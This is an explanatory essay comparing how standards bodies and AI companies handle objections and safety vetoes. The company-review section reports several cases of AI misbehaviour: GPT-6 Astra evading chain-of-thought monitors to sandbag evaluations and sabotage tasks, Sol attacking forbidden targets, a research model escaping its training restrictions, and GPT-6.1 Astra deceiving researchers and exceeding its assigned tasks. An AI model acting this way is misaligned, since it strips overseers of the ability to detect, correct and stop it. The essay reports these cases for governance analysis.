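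The ISO/IEC Directives leave it to the committee's leaders to judge how widely an objection is shared and whether it can be resolved. If they decide that only a minor interest shares it, they record it and carry on. Otherwise they must try in good faith to resolve it. But the Directives describe sustained opposition as "not akin to a right to veto", so the objection is advisory, and the leaders can proceed if they can't resolve it without losing the agreement they already have.

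When national bodies later vote on a draft, it passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical reasons. Suppose only participating members vote, with 17 in favour and 7 against. The draft has 71% in favour but fails because 29% are against. If two of the seven give no technical reasons, their votes are excluded, which leaves 5 of 22 against, or 23%, and the draft passes.

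A national body can't vote yes on the condition that the draft is changed. It has to vote no, but it can state which changes would win its support, so the committee knows how to end the objection. Giving a reason takes little effort, though, since a determined opponent needs only one plausible technical complaint.

Microsoft's Office Open XML document format failed both thresholds in 2007, when ISO announced that 53% of participating members had voted in favour and 26% of all votes were against. Members also submitted about 3,500 comments. Delegates met for five days in early 2008 and settled most of the proposed answers in a written ballot, without discussing them. Enough countries then changed their votes for the format to pass, with 75% in favour and 14% against. Four countries appealed and lost. A vote can therefore force a committee to respond to comments without ensuring that they are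 properly discussed.

ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the joint committee for information technology, told its members about a single aligned edition of the Directives in its second-quarter newsletter. Anyone copying these clauses should check them against that edition.

### Rough consensus at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical rules that let computers communicate over the internet. It has no formal membership, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list, so counting votes would reward whoever recruited the most people. The IETF instead uses rough consensus, which Pete Resnick explained in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014): "Rough consensus is achieved when all issues are addressed, but not necessarily accommodated".

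The chair asks whether anyone finds a proposal unacceptable, instead of asking who likes it. An objector explains the problem, and the group has to consider it. The group may change the text or explain why the drawback is worth accepting. In either case, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees.

Resnick argues that 100 people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus, because the five may have found a flaw that nobody has addressed. A group might also have rough consensus with five in favour and 100 against if the hundred only repeat a point it has already dealt with, for instance because a company asked its staff to join the mailing list and complain.

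The IETF's approach would suit the hospital's security specialist because she would need only a good point that nobody has answered, whereas a two-objector rule would require a colleague's support. Its weakness is that it relies heavily on the chair, who decides whether an answer is good enough and may work for a company with an interest in the result. Participants can appeal, ultimately to the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the IETF's process.

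Resnick also warns against treating exhaustion as agreement. When someone gives in because she is tired of arguing, the technical problem is still there. People are more likely to give in this way when the timetable is tight.

### Formal objections at the W3C

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for the web, including one that lets browsers run machine-learning models. Any individual can file a formal objection to a decision, with reasons and preferably a change that would resolve it. Under rules that W3C adopted in 2023, its staff first try to broker an agreement. If they fail, they have 90 days from the objection to start forming a Council to rule on it. The Council should meet within another 45 days, so an objection can wait about 135 days for that first meeting.

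W3C's Council, made up mainly of members of its two elected advisory groups, upholds or overrules an objection and publishes its reasons. Most Council members will not have written the disputed text. At ISO, IEC and the IETF, by contrast, the person who first judges an objection is usually leading the disputed work.

Until 2023, the director of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee, ruled on objections. In 2017 he overruled objections to Encrypted Media Extensions, which let browsers play copy-protected video. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had wanted legal protection for security researchers who got around the copy protection. Members who disagreed with the ruling forced a vote, but the membership backed it 108 to 57, with 20 abstentions. The standard went ahead, and the foundation, one of W3C's most persistent critics, resigned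 over the decision.

### How Europe's AI standards fell behind

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Providers can show that they comply by following harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a system that meets a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to satisfy the legal requirements the standard covers, so an authority that disagrees has to prove that the system falls short. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021.

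The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed. In the second quarter of 2025 the Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to start. Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat to national officials, gives these dates and projects that the first standards would arrive in the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

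Several groups can object to a JTC 21 draft, but their powers differ greatly. National standards bodies vote at the Enquiry stage, when the public can also comment, and normally again in a Formal Vote on the final text. Approval depends on both the number of members in favour and the populations they represent. The EU also recognises four organisations that speak for consumers, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses. According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), their experts can join any working group, and they can comment and submit opinions on drafts, but they are observers on the main committee and their objections are advisory.

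European Commission officials attend as observers and have no vote. But most companies want a standard for its legal effect, and it has none until the Commission cites it, so the Commission holds a veto over that effect. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can raise a formal objection, and the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission set out these powers in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

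The EU pays part of the cost of participating. It gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for work on all kinds of standards, not only those for AI. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost still cause difficulties. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the ombudsman's inquiry, argues that a few large companies dominate the work on AI.

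The Commission replies, citing a survey of the committee, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. But only 146 of 195 eligible people answered. If the other 49 all worked for industry, the share could be as low as 38%. A count of experts also doesn't measure how much time each can spend on objections.

### The measures of October 2025

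On 30 September 2025, CEN and CENELEC's technical boards, which oversee all their standards work, stopped the committee from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the further measures they agreed at a meeting on 14–16 October. A small drafting group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". If a draft passed its Enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a Formal Vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. The boards wanted the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026.

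Leaders of several standards projects asked the boards to bring back the consensus process. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they objected that handing the drafts to handpicked experts went against the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation.

The boards called the package exceptional and temporary. They argued that they had a duty to balance timely delivery against inclusiveness and consensus. They also pointed out that working groups would still see each draft and that the Enquiry would remain open to everyone. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, they had decided that further bargaining would raise decision-making costs by more than it would reduce external costs.

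The boards' defence is weaker when the measures are taken together. A working group normally has to reach consensus before its draft moves on. If it receives a draft only for final comments, its members can advise but may be unable to hold it back. They could repeat their objections at the Enquiry through a national body, but if the draft passed, the committee could publish it before answering those objections. The text might therefore be published without anyone having had to resolve an expert's serious reservation.

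How much deferring a comment matters depends on how soon the next version appears. The boards promised to start work on it immediately after publication. A revision should be quicker than a new standard, but if it took the 3.1 years that CEN and CENELEC need on average to draft a harmonised standard of their own, a comment deferred at the end of 2026 would wait until early 2030. That delay is acceptable for a comment about an unclear heading, but much harder to justify for one about a missing test that would have revealed a dangerous system. The boards could have deferred minor comments and still required an answer to any claim that the draft fell short of the law.

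The measures may have been milder in practice than on paper. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported in November that the chair had prepared an implementation plan to take account of the experts' concerns. Working groups kept reviewing objections to several drafts that winter, but had to work quickly.

### Reviewing objections against the clock

When experts comment on a JTC 21 draft, the editor proposes an answer to each comment. Anyone who disagrees with an answer can file a reconsideration request, which the working group examines. This saves meeting time because the group doesn't have to discuss answers that nobody disputes. It also makes the editor's answer the default, so the answer will probably stand if the commenter misses the deadline for requesting reconsideration.

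The committee's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025 adopted a calendar that strictly limited the time for resolving comments. Any such limit would be hard to meet for the draft on risk management, which had attracted more than 400 reconsideration requests, as ETUC reported in its December edition. At ten minutes each, 400 requests would take about 67 hours, or nearly ten seven-hour days. The working group finished the draft in December, having saved time by setting aside contributions for a catalogue of risks, which it planned to take up as a separate project in 2026.

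Later drafts had tight schedules. For the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, the editor sent out answers in December, experts had until 4 January to challenge them, and the group reviewed the challenges on 7 and 9 January. For the draft on accuracy and robustness, requests closed on 27 January and the review began the next day. If the group had spent only two seven-hour days on the risk management requests, it would have had about two minutes for each.

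A short comment window over Christmas makes objecting harder, even without a fee. A large company can divide a draft among several employees, while a union's only expert has to read all of it. The time limit also restricts an expert who has just found a serious error as much as one who keeps raising the same rejected point.

### The first vote under the new rules

The first draft to reach the Enquiry set out how AI providers should manage quality. Its working group had agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, but national bodies rejected it in January 2026, both by number of members and by population. ETUC reported in February that they and other commenters had submitted 1,288 comments.

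The shortcut applied only to drafts that passed, so the committee could not postpone these comments. The editor prepared answers to all of them, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in early March for reconsideration requests. At seven hours a day, the meeting would have allowed about 1.6 minutes per comment, so the group could have discussed only a minority of them at any length.

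CEN and CENELEC then held the Formal Vote they had hoped to skip. Voting closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence*. The standard passed, and by the end of July CEN-CENELEC had announced its publication as EN 18286 in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The consumer organisation had contributed from the start, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes the result as a stronger safeguard for consumers against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI.

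National bodies could vote down a draft from a unanimous working group because working groups consist of individual experts, while national bodies cast the votes and may consult many people who were not in the room. The shortcut may also have encouraged negative votes. Normally a national body can approve a draft and expect the committee to consider its comments before publication. Under the October rule, a yes vote would have helped defer those comments to the next version, so a body that wanted an answer before publication had a reason to vote no. There is no public evidence that any body voted no for this reason, but a designer should expect that if mild objections have no effect on the current draft, some bodies can turn to blocking it instead.

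The rejection did not cause much delay. The Formal Vote closed 140 days after the Enquiry ended on 22 January, and the standard still appeared before the boards' target of the fourth quarter. It is harder to judge from outside whether those months improved the text.

The other standards are further behind. Consultation notices from the Finnish standards body SFS (2026) and from DIN (*AI Risk Management*, 2026) give different national dates for the risk management draft. The cybersecurity dates below come from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, and the status of the remaining standards comes from Portail Qualité's July list.

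| Standard | Latest known step |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Published by the end of July 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Public consultation from May to July 2026 in Finland and from September to November in Germany |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Sent to Enquiry in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229, now in three parts) | In development in July 2026 |
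| Bias and datasets (prEN 18283 and prEN 18284) | In development in July 2026 |

Publication doesn't give EN 18286 legal effect. Lumenova AI's *A Summary of EN 18286:2026* (2025), which the company updated after the standard's approval, notes that the Official Journal had not yet cited it.

### Whether objections caused the delay

The requested standards missed their April 2025 deadline before any of them had reached the Enquiry, the stage at which national bodies vote, so those votes cannot have caused the delay. The secretariat did not expect mature drafts until the last quarter of that year. If objections caused the delay, they must have arisen inside the working groups.

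The deadline also gave the committee only 23 months, while home-grown harmonised standards took an average of 3.1 years to draft in 2024, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*. The AI Act wasn't final when the work began, and its publication in the Official Journal in July 2024 left only nine months to match the drafts to the law. EN 18286 came out about three years and two months after the first request, close to the average. The comparison is rough, since drafting may start some time after a request, but the committee would probably have missed the deadline even with unusually little disagreement.

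At the Copenhagen plenary, Commission representatives attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. The secretariat similarly cited the technical difficulty of first-of-their-kind standards and the number of experts new to drafting, but it also acknowledged that building consensus takes time.

These causes are hard to separate. Inexperienced authors tend to write unclear drafts, which attract more comments. The 400 requests on risk management could result from the shortage of expertise or from real disagreement about how much companies should have to do. Some could also be stalling, since a company that faces new duties may profit from delay. Nobody has published a breakdown of the requests that would settle this.

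The Commission's checks also took time. In February 2025 it reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. It later found enough wrong with the cybersecurity draft that the drafters rewrote it. The risk management draft went to the Commission in December 2025, and public consultation began five months later, in May. That wait was longer than the final effort to answer the 400 requests, but the Commission may not be responsible for all of it, because the committee also needed approval for a revised scope.

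CEN and CENELEC blame such checks for much of the time that harmonised standards take. They point out that home-grown standards without harmonisation take 2.6 years to draft, about six months less than harmonised ones. But the checks may not account for the whole difference, because harmonised standards give companies a legal advantage and may therefore be more contentious. An early check can also prevent a longer delay if the Commission would otherwise refuse to cite the finished standard.

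Each organisation places most of the responsibility elsewhere, and outsiders can't easily check their explanations. The committee's minutes are not public, and its membership list omits employers. The Commission argued that it must refuse access to preparatory documents because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, raised the lack of access in a letter in April 2026. In November, she asked the Commission for greater transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Even an anonymous log would show whether objections were holding up the work, if it recorded each objection, the time spent on it and the change it produced.

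On present evidence, objections probably contributed less to the missed 2025 deadline than the late legal text, the short timetable and the shortage of experienced drafters. Objections did delay EN 18286 in 2026. The standard missed its original deadline by about 15 months, and its rejection at Enquiry would explain only about a third of that delay, even if the committee could have published it immediately after a successful Enquiry.

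The October measures therefore address only part of the problem. A small group of experienced drafters is a sensible response to a shortage of expertise, but skipping the Formal Vote and deferring comments saves time at the end of the process, which none of the drafts had reached.

### How late standards moved the law

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 whether or not the standards were ready. If the standards were late, providers would have had to work out for themselves how to comply. This gave them a reason to finish the standards, but also a reason to ask for more time.

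On 19 November 2025, a month after the boards' measures, the Commission proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. This would have solved the companies' problem, but it would also have let anyone who wanted the duties to start later delay them by prolonging arguments in JTC 21. Even a weak objection to a standard could have held up the law. In the price formula, the private gain from objecting would have risen for every company facing the duties.

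Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the law passed in 2026 delays the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The duties start in August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The duties, including risk management and human oversight, remain in place. The requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect in August 2026 as planned.

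Fixed dates give members of a standards committee less to gain by stalling, but only if they believe the dates will hold. Legislators have already postponed them once. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has mostly given itself more time and left its excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. Someone who thinks the demands are reasonable could also object to the postponement, because people who apply for jobs or public benefits will wait longer for protection.

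The new date may not leave much time. EN 18286 was published about six months after its Enquiry ended, and CEN and CENELEC put the Commission's average time to cite a standard at 0.7 years in 2026, or a little over eight months. If the risk management standard takes as long, the Commission would cite it in the Official Journal around September 2027, counting from the end of the Finnish consultation, or around January 2028, after the duties begin, counting from the end of the German one. A draft that passed its first vote would move faster, especially if the committee deferred the comments.

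The postponement also weakens the case for deferring serious comments. The boards adopted their measures when the duties were less than ten months away. The duties now start in December 2027, so the committee has more time to answer a serious comment before companies need the standard, although it still has to leave time for the Commission's review.

If standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications", which companies can also use to show that they comply. In February 2026 it had no plans to write any for the AI Act, but it was considering guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. In October it proposed clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and clearer rules on when it can use common specifications, as part of a plan to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according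 to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

A credible fallback would change what a JTC 21 member can gain by holding out. If no agreement means no standard, a company that dislikes a strict test can keep objecting and lose nothing. If the Commission will write its own test after a fixed date, the company risks getting a test it likes even less. A consumer group that fears the Commission's test would be too weak faces the same risk, so both have a reason to settle. But the Commission would need enough experts to write a sound specification, and it attributed the delay to a shortage of them.

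## Handling objections in company reviews of AI models

A standards committee may need three years to agree on a text, but a company that reviews its own model can decide within days because the same executives choose the tests, judge the results and set the launch date. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or training on safety grounds. They published long explanations of the risks but very little about who had objected.

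### Who can recommend, approve and override

OpenAI staff first run automated tests of a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while limiting the risk. A member who wants a long delay therefore has to explain why a smaller measure wouldn't do, which makes objecting a little harder. The chair makes any final decisions for the group, so one member's dissent may never reach the chief executive.

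The chief executive then decides, but outsiders on the board's Safety and Security Committee can still block a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. In the EU, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee severe risks, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives them no explicit power to stop a release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, requires a model to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. If nobody finishes the review, the model should stay at its current stage. Training takes place without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

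Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide together whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Both must agree, so the officer can in principle block approval. Before going ahead, they must show their decision and any internal or outside feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees are outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic, which set up the trust so that they could choose a majority of the company's directors. They can't stop a release themselves, but they can replace directors who let a dangerous one through. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind.

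Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Under its February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company draws up a response plan when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability, and a body such as its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the plan. Outsiders test some of the company's models but have no vote on the plan. Of the three developers, only OpenAI appears to let people outside its workforce halt a release directly, but they depend on the company to tell them what it plans to do.

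### How OpenAI delayed and released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, its next major model, after two events in the summer of 2026. In one, AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved. In the other, preliminary tests suggested that Astra might reach the *Preparedness Framework*'s Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without a person guiding each step.

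The main steps over the next few months were these:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Reported that it had paused staff access to a long-running model, then restored some of it |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and judged its safeguards sufficient |
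| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Ended the September pause |

The August pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward good results. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it used the two weeks to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring.

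The evidence of Astra's hacking ability was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those problems in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In a separate expert assessment, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file.

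Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. After the two-week pause, however, it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and delayed only the larger runs. OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt began only when it confirmed the rating on 1 September, by which time the safeguards were ready. But in August it could not rule out the Critical level, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating a model as above the threshold in that situation. OpenAI also wrote the new safeguards and judged their adequacy itself.

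It isn't clear who objected, if anyone did. OpenAI's assessment and its release announcement use "we" throughout, and neither mentions the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive's decision or the board's committee. OpenAI hasn't connected Astra with either of the two delays that Kolter's committee formally requested. The tests may have made an objection unnecessary, or somebody may have argued for the delay in private. Only the second case would show designers of oversight bodies that an objection worked.

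The delay set some of OpenAI's training back two weeks and its larger runs back further. It also led to the continuing expense of monitoring. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models being monitored, Campus Technology reports, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it would monitor all outside use in which Astra operates tools, at "significant compute cost". The checks also sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work. OpenAI published no total in dollars. It also gave no original launch date, so outsiders can't calculate how late Astra was.

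OpenAI released Astra knowing that its monitors, which read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down as it works), had become less reliable. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation, and sometimes sabotage a task, without being detected. The company gave more weight to Astra's better behaviour when nobody told it to cheat. In a simulated hacking test, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. A cautious reviewer could still have objected, because a model that is better at hiding its intentions might also look safer than it is. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether any reviewer did.

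### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

Some people made their unease public. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September, OpenAI employees had resigned and former researchers had issued widely read warnings. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival developers. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Slowing down may therefore have been cheaper than usual, if computers not needed for training could serve customers instead.

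The next pause followed an accident. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model found a gap in the filters on its training environment and escaped the restrictions. The system for stopping it also failed. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, but hasn't published what this cost or who made the decision. No colleague had to persuade anyone that the danger was real. The failure also showed that the right to stop a model is useless if the switch doesn't work, which discussions of vetoes usually overlook. The 35-second limit that OpenAI announced in November addresses that problem.

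*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported on 28 September that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that it had done worse than earlier models on tests of alignment, which means behaving as its developers intend.

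Jain gave the public explanation, but OpenAI hasn't said whether Jain recommended the cancellation, whether anyone argued against it or who made the final decision. It also hasn't estimated the lost revenue. GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, so OpenAI lost only the extra revenue from an improved model, which was probably much less than GPT-6.1's total sales would have been.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The company's interests happened to allow caution this time. If it had a stronger rival or less money, the same executives could release the model despite the same test results, and outsiders might not know.

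On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, it also proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Training would stop unless somebody wrote down a good reason to continue, whereas it normally goes on until somebody finds a reason to stop it. A worried researcher would then need to find a weakness in an existing argument, which is easier than building a case against the run from scratch. The benefit depends on someone independent reading the documents, since a team under pressure can write a persuasive case for almost anything.

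### Anthropic's November pause

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that developers had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he announced three measures at Anthropic that apply at different points in a model's life.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

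Pausing only the release of a powerful model would still let staff use it internally, where it could escape or help build a more dangerous successor. The training delay postpones those risks, and the 14-day wait gives reviewers time to examine a finished model before it contributes to the next one. The wait works like a suspensive stay, but it starts automatically, so nobody has to pay to object. Two weeks may be too short to find a fault that appears only after months of use.

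Amodei told readers that no single incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that an outside review had appeared a few weeks earlier. For that review, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and thought AI assistance explained much of the change. METR had no power to block anything. It may have influenced the decision, but Amodei didn't present the delay as a response to its findings.

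Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic didn't put a price on the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't treat the news as a serious loss. But other news could have moved the price, and one day's trading is weak evidence of what would happen if competitors caught up. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates. The chance to answer that criticism would have made a delay more attractive to the company, even if safety was the main reason.

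The people involved at Anthropic are almost as hard to identify as those at OpenAI. Amodei announced the measures, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether the Responsible Scaling Officer, the directors or the trustees asked for them, or whether anyone at the company opposed them. Amodei can prolong the training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to the essay quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The release pause lasts until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harm, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026).

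Both conditions leave the company to decide when it has done enough. On the hospital's board, this would be like letting the X-ray model's sponsor both start and end the stay. Amodei seems to recognise the problem, since the essay also calls for mandatory outside testing, evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's, and laws that could block a model whose safeguards lag behind its abilities. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly. Someone who shares that doubt would want a stronger condition for ending the pause than better procedures.

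### Reviews that companies skipped or ignored

A review can fail because nobody asks for it. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to examine new models for serious risks before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of Bing, which used an early version of GPT-4, with some users in India without first getting the board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose about the episode for a June 2024 *New York Times* article. He said the board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's models. It then acknowledged that some had included results from an early GPT-4 and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand, but said the board approved them later.

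OpenAI's own directors didn't know about the missing approval either until an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a board meeting, according to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025). Hagey also describes a meeting at which Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one of them.

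This was a bypass, and lowering the price of objections wouldn't have prevented it, because board members can't object to a test they haven't heard about. A later approval is also a much weaker check, because by then refusal means withdrawing something people already use. A practical protection would be to have someone outside the product team control access to the model and withhold it until they have seen the approval. That would have been difficult here if Microsoft already held its own copy of the model. Two companies that share a review board therefore need to settle who controls access before either one receives the model.

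The AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, examined at length a proposal to put Tasers on drones, but it could only advise. Advice had been enough three years earlier, when Axon accepted the board's recommendation not to put facial recognition on its body cameras.

In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small pilot of the drones. Axon had proposed that police use them only where they might otherwise fire a gun. The members knew the company could go ahead anyway, so they also worked on the safeguards a pilot would need and started a public report.

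On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to place Taser drones in schools and other public places, with surveillance cameras to help direct them. The members had pleaded with the company not to announce it. Axon paused the project on 5 June, and nine members resigned the next day.

The dissenting majority stated its reasons openly, unlike anyone at OpenAI in 2026. Members objected to the weapon and to constant surveillance, which they thought would harm people who already faced too much policing. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, replied that the announcement was meant to start a public discussion and that the company had no settled plan to launch the product.

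It is hard to tell how much the board achieved. Axon stopped the project after public criticism and before the resignations took effect, so the resignations alone can't explain the decision, though they may have made it harder to restart the project quietly. If the vote had been binding, Axon would have had to persuade at least some of the eight opponents before announcing anything, but it could have argued that a plan for schools was a different proposal from a police pilot. A charter that gives a board a veto should therefore require a new vote when the setting or purpose changes.

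### Meta's automated risk reviews

To cut delay, Meta intended to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) by Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of NPR. Previously, human reviewers generally had to approve a new feature before it reached users.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. An AI system usually gives an instant decision that lists the risks and the conditions the team must meet. The team checks that it has met those conditions before launch. A person reviews the project if the team requests it or if the project raises new or complicated risks. Teams used to have to pass human review, but now they may have to request it, and a team with a deadline has little reason to do so.

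Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and checking samples of them, and that experts would still handle difficult ones. That argument is reasonable for small changes, because a reviewer who spends three days on the colour of a button has less time for a feature that shows strangers to children.

Critics doubted that the sorting would stay so simple. According to NPR, internal documents showed that Meta was considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. In Krieger's experience, some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Another former executive warned that faster launches with less opposition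 would cause more harm.

Most of the disagreement is about how well the questionnaire identifies risky projects. Suppose Meta reviews 1,000 changes, 20 of which have a serious fault, and sends 100 to human reviewers. If the questionnaire picks out 15 of the 20, the reviewers can spend ten times as long on each case as before and still see most of the faulty changes. If it does no better than chance, they see only about two, and the automated system has to catch the other 18 or so. Teams also fill in the questionnaire themselves, so a team that doesn't recognise a risk, or prefers to ignore one, can send its own project to the faster automated review.

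The time saved helps only if Meta spends it on the difficult cases. In October 2025 the company cut jobs in the group that reviews risks, citing its progress with automation. With 90% fewer cases and half the staff, each remaining case could still get five times as much attention, but the argument for automation weakens with each reviewer the company removes. Meta hasn't published how many harmful changes the old and new systems caught, so outsiders can't compare their false passes. A fair trial would send a random sample of automated approvals to human reviewers who don't know what the system decided.

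### Thresholds and personal objections

OpenAI set its Critical level in advance, while Axon's board members objected to a particular proposal. A threshold like OpenAI's is usually easier to use. Executives argue about it once, before they know which model will cross it or whose launch it will affect. After that, a tester only has to report a result. A person who objects has to build a case close to the launch date, in front of colleagues whose shares or bonuses may depend on the launch. Protection for staff who dissent removes only part of that difficulty.

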